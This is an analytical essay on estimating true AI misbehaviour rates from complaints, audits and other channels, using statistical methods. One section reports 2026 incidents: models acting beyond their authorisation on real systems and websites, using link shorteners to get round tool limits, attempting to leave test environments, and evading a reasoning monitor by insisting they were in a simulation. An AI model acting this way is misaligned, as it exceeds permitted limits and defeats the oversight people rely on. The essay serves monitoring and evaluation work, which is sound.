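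The betting-style test did well here, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover most of these results. The researchers wanted to detect relative risks of 1.2 or more, which requires a threshold of at least 1.2 × k. To cover every group, the threshold must be at least 1.68 when reports track harm, 2.76 when everyone reports and 3.24 when reports run against harm. Of the twelve combinations in the table, only the slowest, with 16,425 reports, meets this condition. Dai and colleagues call their assumptions about k generally reasonable if outliers are excluded, but an analyst cannot know beforehand whether the group that triggers the alarm is an outlier.

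The test probably still worked because lenders refused the same groups more often at every level of financial health, so even misdirected complaints identified the right groups.

### Finding the shares of use

To apply the method to AI products, an analyst needs each context's share of use. The company that runs a product can get this from its logs. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that an outside organisation collecting reports usually knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain. They also warn that a company could keep unwelcome findings to itself.

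Without such shares, even a well-organised collection of reports cannot support the comparison. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a public catalogue of AI agent failures, cautions that its counts reflect who publishes and cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses substitutes for data on use, taking miles driven in California for automated cars and GitHub stars for open-source deepfake software. Mileage is a fairly direct measure of use, but a star shows only that someone liked or bookmarked a program.

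Companies have begun to publish some usage shares. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, region and users' self-reported age, so an outsider could compare writing's share of complaints with its share of messages. But the data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they could not supply the coding tool's share. They come from a sample of 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI's *Data dictionary* notes that figures for small subsets, such as one topic in one US state, are less precise. An error in the share of use also distorts β, which comes out twice as large if the published share is half the true one.

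The shares of use must also cover the same period as the reports. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal conversations make up about 35% of use of its Claude chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If half of a Saturday's complaints concern personal conversations, β is about 1, but an analyst who used the weekday share would get 1.4. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Using a yearly average would therefore overstate β for tax complaints that week.

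### What counts as one use

A context's share of use also depends on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic measures work conversations in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A conversation about building an app typically takes over three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Suppose a product has equal numbers of app-building and explanation conversations, all of typical length, and 80% of its complaints concern apps. Apps are then overrepresented in complaints compared with their 50% share of conversations, but underrepresented compared with their share of tokens, which is over 90%.

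| Unit of use | Apps' share of use | Apps' share of complaints | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Tokens | 94% | 80% | 0.85 |

App-building's share of complaints is far larger than its share of use by one measure and slightly smaller by the other. Counting messages would produce a third result, because the median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds, while the median session that produces one in the coding tool Claude Code has a single human prompt.

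The two values of β answer different questions, so neither is wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the choice of exposure (the opportunities for failure) is part of what an evaluation measures rather than a correction to add afterwards. An analyst should count conversations to learn how often a conversation goes wrong, but might prefer tokens or actions to learn how often an agent goes wrong for a given amount of work. Published figures do not always allow this choice. OpenAI reports individual use by messages, but its *Enterprise signals* compares Codex with ChatGPT by output tokens, of which Codex produced 64% among business users in June 2026. An analyst cannot combine these figures into one set of shares.

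### Defending a value of k

Even with perfect usage data, the result depends on k. Dai and colleagues suggest first deciding what relative risk would be unacceptable, then how much reporting might vary (k), and calculating the threshold from both. Their tests remain valid if an analyst starts with a low threshold and raises it later on the same data, but that guarantee doesn't cover an analyst who decides that k is probably 1.25 only after seeing a β of 1.6.

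A k of 1.25 would be hard to defend for two products with different users and tasks. In medicine, reporting probabilities differed ninefold across the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed. The method is most useful for a small context with a very large share of the reports. If a context has 5% of the use and 40% of the reports, its β is 8, and even with a k of 3 its true rate is at least 2.7 times the average. A context with half of the use cannot have a β above 2, so with a k of 2 or more the method cannot show that its true rate is above average.

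Comparing deployment contexts instead of groups of people probably makes k larger. Two groups of borrowers may differ in how readily they complain, but they complain about the same kind of refusal, whereas a coding tool and a companion app also differ in how noticeable their failures are. Dai and colleagues mention one use of their method outside demographic groups, checking whether some batches of a medicine are faulty. Patients seldom know or care which batch they received, so they have little reason to report one batch more readily than another, and k should be close to 1 unless the faults differ in how noticeable they are. The nearest equivalent for AI is randomly assigning users to model versions without telling them which version they have. For two separate products, a defensible k would have to come from estimates of the reporting probabilities.

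## Measuring what was not reported

An analyst can estimate reporting probabilities with data that the reports leave out. The most direct source is an audit sample, in which reviewers examine randomly chosen uses whether or not anyone complained. An analyst who cannot read the logs can survey users who did not report anything, compare several reporting channels, count repeat reports, or check how often people report an event whose frequency is already known.

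### Audit samples

Suppose the company behind the coding tool and the companion app draws 5,000 uses of each product at random, and reviewers find 50 misbehaviours in each sample. The estimated true rate is 1% for both products, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. The coding tool gets 200 reports per million uses, or 0.02%, so its users report about 2% of misbehaviours (0.02% / 1%). The companion app gets 50 per million, so its users report about 0.5%. Given the audit's uncertainty, the reporting probabilities are between 1.5% and 2.8% for the coding tool and between 0.4% and 0.7% for the app.

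The ratio of the two true rates is between about 0.7 and 1.5. Ten thousand reviews are therefore enough to reject the idea that the system misbehaves four times as often when it writes code, which complaints could not do however many there were.

An audit also lets the company estimate total misbehaviour from later reports. If coding users keep reporting 2% of misbehaviours, 300 reports the next month suggest about 15,000 misbehaviours. The company would have to repeat the audit now and then, because a new complaint button or a news story could change the reporting rate.

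This assumes that every use had the same chance of selection and that reviewers can recognise misbehaviour in a log. Business customers may forbid the company from reading their conversations, in which case the audit covers only everyone else's conversations. Some harm does not appear in the log, such as when a user acts on bad advice after closing the app.

### Rare misbehaviour

Random samples work badly for rare events. If a serious misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, 95% of samples of 5,000 will contain no cases. A reviewer who finds none can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%, sixty times the true rate. Finding 50 cases would take about five million reviews, and each product has only one million uses a month.

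Reviewers can find more cases by oversampling suspicious uses, as long as the analyst knows each use's chance of selection. The analyst then divides each case found by that chance, as in inverse-probability weighting of ratings, but sets the probabilities instead of having to estimate them. Take an assistant with 100 million uses and 1,000 serious misbehaviours, and software that flags 100,000 uses as suspicious:

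| | Uses | Misbehaviours | Uses reviewed | Found on average | Each one found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 45 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 99,900,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 19,980 |

The 45 cases give an estimate of 900, with an interval from about 640 to 1,160, whereas reviewing 10,000 randomly chosen uses would probably have found none. But the reviewers will find one of the 100 cases that the software missed in only about one audit in 200, and the estimate will then jump to about 20,900. If they find none in 5,000 unflagged uses, there could still be up to 60,000 missed cases. Oversampling therefore gives a good lower estimate of the number of rare events but hardly any upper limit. An analyst who compares two contexts this way has to assume that the software misses a similar share of cases in both.

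Much depends on how well the software picks out bad uses. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Doubling the rate helps little with rare events, since it would turn one case in 100,000 into one in 50,000. Sheahan also does not give the violation rates themselves, which could be 2% and 1% or 40% and 20%.

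The method found problems that users seemed not to have noticed, sometimes by luck. In one conversation the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The search picked it out because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. It would probably have missed a calmer user with the same request, or a user who enjoyed being flattered.

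### Mistakes by reviewers

Companies increasingly use language models as reviewers, because people cannot read millions of conversations. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of misbehaviours and wrongly flags 1% of good uses. In the coding tool's audit sample, it flags 45 of the 50 misbehaviours and about 50 of the 4,950 good uses, so the misbehaviour rate appears to be 1.9% instead of 1%. If companion conversations are harder to judge and the model wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, the app's rate appears to be 2.9%, even though the two products behave identically.

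Human experts can measure the judge's error rates in each context by checking a random sample of its verdicts, including uses it passed. The equation for imperfect diagnostic tests then converts the judge's figure into an estimate of the true rate. This correction doesn't work for rare events unless the judge is extremely accurate. If one use in 100,000 involves misbehaviour, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good uses raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

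As with the scoring of posts in the X study, a judge's accuracy on a test full of bad examples does not predict its accuracy in ordinary use. Flags from the judge described above are correct 99% of the time when half the examples are bad, but only 48% of the time when 1% are. Sheahan's test of OpenAI's judges deliberately included a higher share of problematic behaviour than real traffic does, but it was still a fair way to compare the judges with each other. Newer models did better, mainly because they missed fewer cases.

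### Asking users who stayed silent

Hansen and Hurwitz (1946), in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*, proposed a remedy for postal surveys that many people ignore. Interviewers visit a random subsample of those who did not reply, and their answers stand in for everyone who stayed silent:

**estimated rate = share who replied × rate among them + share who stayed silent × rate in the subsample**

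Suppose a company asks 10,000 randomly chosen users whether their last conversation went wrong. A thousand reply, and 30% of them say yes. The company then picks 450 of the 9,000 silent users at random and persuades all of them to answer, perhaps by phoning and paying them, and 8% say yes. The estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 8% = 10.2%, give or take about two points, compared with 30% from the first round alone.

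The calculation requires no assumption about why people stayed silent, but nearly everyone in the subsample must answer. If only 225 of the 450 answer, and 18 of them report a problem, the rate among silent users could be anywhere from 4% to 54%, depending on the other 225. The estimate for all users would then range from 6.6% to 52%. Following up persistently with a few hundred people is therefore better than sending thousands of reminders.

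Even a follow-up survey that everyone answered would record only the misbehaviour that users noticed and minded. In the running example, 40% of coding users would mention a misbehaviour if asked, compared with 10% of companion users. If the true rate is 1% in both products, the survey would find problems in 0.4% of coding uses and 0.1% of companion uses, still a ratio of four to one. The gap remains because follow-up removes only differences in finding and filling in the complaint form, and the two groups do not differ there.

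### Overlap between channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry the mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two channels that record some of the same events. Suppose 200 events reach a company's complaint form, 100 appear in public posts, and 10 appear in both. The form caught 10 of the 100 posted events. If it caught 10% of all events too, there were 200 / 0.1 = 2,000:

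**estimated events = events in channel 1 × events in channel 2 / events in both**

The two channels together recorded 290 different events, so about 1,710 would be missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because only 10 events appear in both channels, and it ranges from about 1,100 to 4,100. It also depends on the analyst recognising when a complaint and an anonymous post describe the same event. If the analyst misses half the matches, the estimate doubles.

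A more serious weakness is the assumption that an event in one channel is as likely as any other event to appear in the second. People who post screenshots may also be more likely to complain. If that raises the overlap from 10 to 40, the estimate falls to 500. If people instead report through one channel and feel they have done enough, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

The channels can also be dependent because some events are easier to see than others, even if nobody deliberately uses both channels. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 events are blatant and 1,800 are subtle. Complaints include 100 of each kind, and posts include 50 of each. If the channels are independent within each kind, they share about 25 blatant events and 3 subtle ones, and the formula gives about 700 events instead of 2,000. Estimating blatant and subtle events separately would correct the error, but the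 analyst would have to know which feature makes events easy to see. The estimate also leaves out events that nobody could notice.

The 2026 investigations of AI agents were not independent of each other. After Reuters described agents, believed to be OpenAI's, using an abandoned German wiki as a message board, volunteers searched for other sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, one volunteer gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, much of it unconfirmed. They could find only agents that resembled those already known. They were also looking for sites that Reuters had missed, which makes the overlap between the two sets of findings artificially small.

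Companies and outside investigators also exchange findings. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce came across details of OpenAI agents' activity on government websites and told OpenAI. If OpenAI then adds those cases to its own list, the two lists will overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the formula will underestimate the number of undiscovered cases. With three or more lists, an analyst can model some of this dependence but still needs an assumption about the cases that every list missed.

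### Repeat reports of one incident

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows how to measure reporting with a single channel. It uses more than 100,000 reports from residents of New York and more than 900,000 from residents of Chicago about problems such as fallen trees and potholes. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it exists, so the speed at which further reports of it arrive measures how readily people there report.

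The calculation starts after the first report and stops when the city deals with the problem. The number of repeat reports divided by the time is the reporting rate, λ. If reports arrive at random at that rate, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, and the share of incidents that someone reports within T days is 1 − exp(−λT). Here is an invented example:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
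| Reported trees | 100 | 100 |
| Days each tree stays after its first report | 10 | 10 |
| Repeat reports | 200 | 50 |
| Reports per tree per day (λ) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Share reported within 10 days | 86% | 39% |

The count has to exclude first reports. Every tree on the list has one, however readily residents report, so including them would make district A's residents look twice as ready to report instead of four times.

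*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* found substantial differences in reporting between neighbourhoods in both cities, along socioeconomic lines. The method's main advantage is that it makes no assumption about how often incidents happen. However, it assumes that reports of the same incident are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and it requires the city to record duplicate reports. It works mainly for public incidents, which different people can come across separately.

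Most conversations with an AI system have only one human witness, so they can't produce independent repeat reports. The method might work for a chatbot that posts replies on a social network, or for agents that leave traces on public websites. Even there, one report can prompt others. The viral email case in the X study drew 112 posts, many presumably from people who had only read about it. Treating those posts as independent would greatly exaggerate users' readiness to report. On a developer forum, one report may instead discourage others, because a programmer who sees that somebody has already described a fault has less reason to report it.

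### Events that affect every context

Server failures, which could serve as controls for reporting odds ratios, can also help an analyst who compares reported rates. Suppose a failure interrupts 10,000 uses of the coding tool and 10,000 of the companion app. If coding users file 400 reports about it and companion users file 100, coding users seem to be four times as ready to report. Dividing the ratio of misbehaviour reports by this figure gives the ratio of the true rates:

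**p_a / p_b = (reported rate in a / reported rate in b) / (outage reports in a / outage reports in b)**

In the running example, this gives 4 / 4 = 1, which is correct. But the outage report counts of 400 and 100 are unrealistic, because the two groups of users differ only in how often they notice problems and object to them, and everybody notices an outage and objects to it. Each product would produce 500 outage reports. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the two groups report equally readily and that the coding tool misbehaves four times as often.

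A faulty update that makes both products give the same outdated fact might serve as a subtler control, provided the logs record how often each product gave it. A company with such logs could usually run an audit instead, so the method is mostly useful to outsiders, who may learn of an outage from a public status page.

### What companies searched in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies searched their own records for misbehaviour that had gone unreported, often because those affected did not know about it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two organisations had not detected Anthropic's models entering their systems during tests. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website in July. The police learned of it in October,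 when Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in their records marked as spam. The probability that the affected organisations would report such events themselves was zero.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which Claude also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

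Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it planned the search. Reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts the software set aside would show more directly how much it misses.

Whether Claude's review catches misbehaviour can depend on the behaviour itself. Anthropic tested several monitors, including some that read a model's written reasoning, on the known incidents. These would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model kept asserting that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Still, if models that rationalise what they do are harder to catch, a monitor's records will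 under-represent them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal impact. These examples from tests and internal use are evidence that the behaviours occur, but estimating how often would require the number of comparable runs. Whoever receives a form has a record of it, whereas the use of a link shortener would probably be visible only in Anthropic's own logs.

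On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the framework covers cases in which models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. Because OpenAI selected the cases, six reports in six months do not imply a rate of one incident a month. Huamani and Burke report that nine days later OpenAI disclosed more activity from what its chief executive called an extensive and continuing review of agents' internet use during training and testing.

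The largest figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from tests and real use. The total includes unsuccessful attempts, and some of the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The only denominator given is the number of test runs the companies conduct, which is "hundreds of thousands" or more. If there were 30,000 incidents in 300,000 runs, the rate would be 10%, but the same number in as many transcripts as Anthropic searched would be a rate of 0.006%.

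### Why a search does not give a rate

Some of the 2026 figures have a denominator, but each describes a different context, and most of these contexts are unusual. The UK AI Security Institute's figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| What was examined | What was found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK institute, with internet access and without the usual safeguards | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 21% |
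| Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 in which the task required leaving a closed test environment | Attempts to leave it | 1.5% |
| About 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search | 6 runs, in 3 incidents | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed in the wider search | 7 runs, in 4 incidents | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All 481 million transcripts in the wider search | The same 7 runs | 1 in 69 million |

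The UK institute's 21% is a proper rate, with an interval of about 11% to 35%, but it applies only to one model attempting to hack a target under those conditions. The last three rows mostly cover the same incidents, and the rate falls by a factor of nearly 3,000 as the search adds transcripts in which similar incidents were unlikely. None of the rows estimates how often Claude misbehaves when customers use it. Anthropic thinks its four incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but searching test transcripts cannot confirm it.

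The definition of a finding matters as much as the denominator. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a check of recent tests found no model that had broken out of the company's standard closed environment, but did find models that had used gaps left by faulty settings. Counting only breakouts would give zero and miss these models, which reached beyond their intended limits. The company has also installed software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, so future records may contain more attempts and fewer completed escapes even if the models do not change.

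Disclosure dates, like the dates on which editors add entries to the AI Incident Database, mainly show when somebody looked for incidents. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One of the incidents dated from April, and the one Anthropic found in August dated from January. A company that had not searched would seem to have had no incidents.

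Targeted searches were still the right way to find these incidents. A random sample of 5,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about one chance in 14,000 of including any of the seven runs. But a search can support an estimate only if reviewers also examine a sample of the transcripts it does not return, drawn with known probabilities. Outsiders rarely have the access to do this. METR may be an exception, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide-ranging access for at least eight weeks, including to transcripts outside the period of the incidents. It could use that access to draw a random sample.

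## How large a difference in reporting would explain the gap

An analyst who cannot audit a company's logs usually has no measurement of the reporting probabilities. The reports still limit what the true rates could be, and the analyst can calculate how much reporting would have to differ between two contexts to explain the whole gap in reported misbehaviour.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a method that assumes nothing about missing outcomes. The analyst first supposes that every unreported use went well, and then that every one went badly. If all the reports are true, this gives

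**reported rate ≤ p_c ≤ reported rate + share of uses without a report**

With 200 verified reports from a million uses, the coding tool's true rate of misbehaviour is between 0.02% and 100%. For the companion app, with 50 reports, the range is 0.005% to 100%. The width of each range equals the share of uses without a report, so more uses would not narrow it if reporting habits stayed the same.

The method is more informative when fewer outcomes are missing. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) used a survey of Zambian adults in which about 32% of HIV test results were missing. Prevalence was 11.7% if all the missing results were counted as negative and 43.5% if they were all counted as positive.

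To narrow the limits for complaints, the analyst has to assume something about reporting:

| Assumption about both products | Coding tool's true rate | Companion app's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% to 100% | 0.005% to 100% |
| Users report at least 1 misbehaviour in 1,000 | 0.02% to 20% | 0.005% to 5% |
| They report between 0.1% and 10% | 0.2% to 20% | 0.05% to 5% |
| They report between 0.5% and 5% | 0.4% to 4% | 0.1% to 1% |

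Even the last row does not show which product has the higher true rate of misbehaviour. Coding users could be ten times as likely to report it as companion users, or a tenth as likely, so the coding tool's true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40 times the app's.

Manski notes that the statistician Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954 but later judged its limits too wide to be useful. Manski replies that wide limits accurately reflect what the data support, and that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. For a complaint form, the first row is useless for decisions, but it shows that everything in the later rows comes from the assumptions.

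Some assumptions largely determine the result. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied the infection rate in Illinois when about 0.5% of people there had been tested. They assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. These assumptions narrowed the possible infection rate to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that allowing 40% of negative results to be wrong keeps the upper limit at 40% or more, even if every test is negative. He instead assumed that the test detects 70% to 95% of infections. If a tenth of tests are positive, this lowers the upper limit from 46% to 14%. For the same reason, an analyst of complaints should put limits on the reporting probability rather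 than directly on the share of unreported uses that went badly.

For ratings, the equivalent of the assumption about untested people is that unrated uses are no worse than rated ones. In the earlier context with 20 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 uses, this puts the true rate between 2% and 71%. If the odds of rating a bad use are at least five times those of rating a good one, Stoye's formula lowers the upper limit to 34%. The assumption fails where users like the misbehaviour, and it doesn't narrow the range for complaints, where the upper limit stays at 100%.

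Several sets of limits can be combined if they describe the same true rate. Suppose the same model handles the same tasks in three countries, and the limits are 0.2% to 3%, 0.5% to 8% and 0.1% to 2%. The shared rate must then lie between 0.5% and 2%. If the ranges had not overlapped, at least one assumption would have been wrong. Checking for overlap is one of the few ways to detect a wrong assumption about reporting from the reports themselves.

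Verified reports set a lower limit on how often a system misbehaves, and that limit can also be enough to settle a comparison. Say an audit found that an old version misbehaved in 0.01% of uses, and users file verified reports on 0.02% of a new version's uses. Unless the difference is due to chance, the new version is worse, however many cases went unreported. Similarly, the FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, guidance for drug companies, says that a reporting rate above an event's normal frequency may be a strong warning. A rate below it isn't reassuring, because events are under-reported.

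### The tipping point

An analyst may have a better idea of how two groups of users compare than of how often either group reports. Without false reports,

p_a / p_b = (reported rate in a / reported rate in b) / (r_a / r_b)

The coding tool's reported rate is four times the companion app's. If its users are twice as likely to report a given instance of misbehaviour, its true rate is twice the companion app's. If they are four times as likely, the true rates are equal, and if they are eight times as likely, the coding tool's true rate is half the companion app's. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* calls this kind of calculation a tipping-point analysis. The analyst finds the value of the unknown quantity at which the conclusion would change and asks whether that value is plausible.

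Allowing for chance, a slightly smaller difference in reporting could explain the gap. With 200 and 50 reports, the 95% interval for the ratio of reported rates runs from 2.9 to 5.5, so a 2.9-fold difference in reporting would make the data compatible with equal behaviour.

A fourfold difference in reporting between programmers and companion users would not be surprising, given how much the reporting of drug side effects varies, but a fortyfold difference would need a special explanation. Reporting of side effects differed ninefold across the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed. In the thyroxine scare, regions with heavy press coverage produced 3.6 times as many reports per head as Auckland.

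The analyst can also estimate each step separately. Suppose surveys suggest that coding users are 1 to 3 times as likely to notice a misbehaviour, 1 to 2 times as likely to object to it, and 0.8 to 1.25 times as likely to complete the form. Multiplying the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives a combined range of 0.8 to 7.5. If these are 95% ranges and their errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives 1.2 to 4.9, and the coding tool's true rate is then between 0.8 and 3.2 times the app's. Independence is doubtful, since a survey that overestimates how much users notice may also overestimate how much they object. The analyst should set the ranges before looking at the gap, because someone who has seen it can easily find reasons for an upper limit just below four.

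### How false reports move it

If v_c is the share of a context's reports that are true, the formula becomes

**p_a / p_b = (reported rate in a / reported rate in b) × (v_a / v_b) / (r_a / r_b)**

The next table keeps the totals at 200 and 50 and changes only the number of false reports.

| False reports, coding tool | False reports, companion app | True reports | Difference in reporting that would explain the gap |
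|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 and 50 | 4-fold |
| 40 | 40 | 160 and 10 | 16-fold |
| 100 | 10 | 100 and 40 | 2.5-fold |
| 150 | 0 | 50 and 50 | None needed |

In the second row, users of both products mistakenly report about one good use in 25,000. These mistaken reports raise both products' reporting rates equally, which hides most of the relative difference between them, so removing them strengthens the case against the coding tool. Reviewers can estimate v_c by checking a random sample of reports from each product, which takes far less work than auditing all uses.

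### Adjusting the unrated uses

Ratings allow a different sensitivity analysis, because they include good outcomes. A pattern-mixture model describes rated and unrated uses separately and links them through an assumed difference, δ (delta):

**odds of a bad use among unrated uses = e^δ × odds among rated uses**

If δ is zero, the ratings are missing at random. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains that δ expresses an assumption and does not come from the data.

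In the Zambian survey, Leacy and colleagues suspected that people who knew or feared that they had HIV were more likely to refuse the test. With δ at zero, they estimated a prevalence of 18.1%. When they assumed that the odds of infection were five times as high among people without a result, the estimate rose to 24.9%. They chose their range for δ using expert opinion and a study in Malawi of how people with known results responded to later offers of a test.

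A similar change has a much larger effect on ratings, because so few uses are rated. With 20 thumbs-down and 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 uses, the estimated true rate of bad uses is 71% if the odds of a bad use are the same among unrated uses as among rated ones (δ = 0). The estimate falls to 34% if the odds are a fifth as high among unrated uses, and to 20% if they are an eleventh as high.

A comparison between contexts can be less sensitive to δ than either estimate. The other context in that example had 10 thumbs-down and 9 thumbs-up, and the odds of a bad rating were 2.25 times as high in the first context. If δ is the same in both contexts, the first still looks worse. The ranking changes only if e^δ is more than about 2.25 times as large in the second context as in the first.

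For complaints, the analyst has to add unreported misbehaviours directly. If the companion app had 150 more unreported misbehaviours per million uses than the coding tool, the true rates would be equal. Those 150 cases in a million could easily go unnoticed, even though they would account for the fourfold gap.

### Bounds on selection bias

Selection can also distort data in which experts have judged every recorded use. Suppose researchers ask users of both products to donate conversations, and experts find misbehaviour in 8% of the donated coding conversations and 2% of the companion ones. The comparison would be distorted if users donated unusually long conversations from one product and unusually short ones from the other, and long conversations contained misbehaviour more often.

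Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, prove how far an unmeasured factor like length could inflate the ratio:

**largest bias = [M_a × D_a / (M_a + D_a − 1)] × [M_b × D_b / (M_b + D_b − 1)]**

Here a is the coding tool and b is the companion app. M is the probability that a long conversation goes wrong divided by the probability that a short one does. D_a is the share of donated coding conversations that are long divided by the share of undonated ones that are long. D_b is defined for companion conversations in the reverse order, as the share of undonated ones that are long divided by the share of donated ones that are long.

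Suppose long conversations are three times as risky as short ones in both products, D_a is 2 and D_b is 1.5. The largest possible bias is then 1.5 × 1.29 = 1.93, so the true ratio is at least 4 / 1.93, or about 2.1. If the two risk ratios and the two D values are all equal, each must be at least √4 + √(4 − √4), or about 3.4, to explain the entire gap. If donated conversations are riskier than the rest in both products, only the first bracket applies, and both of its numbers would have to reach about 7.5.

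The proof requires that, among conversations of the same product and length, users are as likely to donate bad ones as good ones. If people donate a conversation because they noticed a problem, the unmeasured factor has to include whether they noticed one. Conversations with a noticed problem are nearly all bad, so M becomes very large and the bound is almost uninformative. The method is therefore better suited to donated conversations than to complaints.

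An attempt to equalise detection can introduce a new bias, as it did in a study of oestrogen and endometrial cancer. Women taking oestrogen had about 12 times the odds of endometrial cancer, but Horwitz and Feinstein suspected that this was because doctors were finding more of their cancers. They compared only women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure, and the odds ratio fell to 2.3. Later work showed that this restriction had biased the result. Smith and VanderWeele calculate that selection could account for the whole drop only if, among women not taking oestrogen, cancer was more than 5.2 times as common in those who had the procedure. That is quite plausible, since doctors order such procedures because of symptoms. An analyst who compares only AI conversations that a support team has investigated could make the same mistake.

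### When channels agree

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) argue in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* that agreement between methods strengthens a conclusion when the methods' main biases have unrelated causes, and most of all when those biases would push the results in opposite directions. They also require that the methods address the same question and that analysts account for differences in the timing and duration of exposure when comparing results.

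Suppose coding agent A receives three times as many complaints per use on a public forum as coding agent B, but A's users are known to post more. Refund claims are probably biased the other way, because B's maker grants refunds with one click and A's maker requires a long form. If A still has 1.5 times as many refund claims per use, both channels suggest that A fails more often. If the analyst is right about the direction of each bias, the true ratio of A's failure rate to B's lies between 1.5 and 3.

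Agreement between channels is much weaker evidence when one news story could have raised reports in all of them. Suppose complaints, public posts and app-store reviews each have an 80% chance of rising if the system has become worse, and a 20% chance if it has not. If nothing else links the channels, a rise in all three is 64 times as likely when the system has become worse as when it has not. If the channels always move together, it is only 4 times as likely, the same as for one channel. *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that different methods can agree because they share faulty data, such as misclassified outcomes. Three analyses of the same posts on X would have this weakness.

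A rise in complaints can reflect both publicity and a real fault. On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints that Claude's performance had declined. An outsider could not have told from the number of complaints how many were due to the coverage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the reports to three changes affecting the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the company's API, through which developers use the models directly, so there was a real difference in behaviour between those products and the API.

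InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely because each change affected different users at different times. If complaints about a feature begin when a change reaches its users rather than when a news story appears, publicity is a poor explanation for them. An analyst who dismissed such inconsistent complaints as noise might have missed this kind of pattern.

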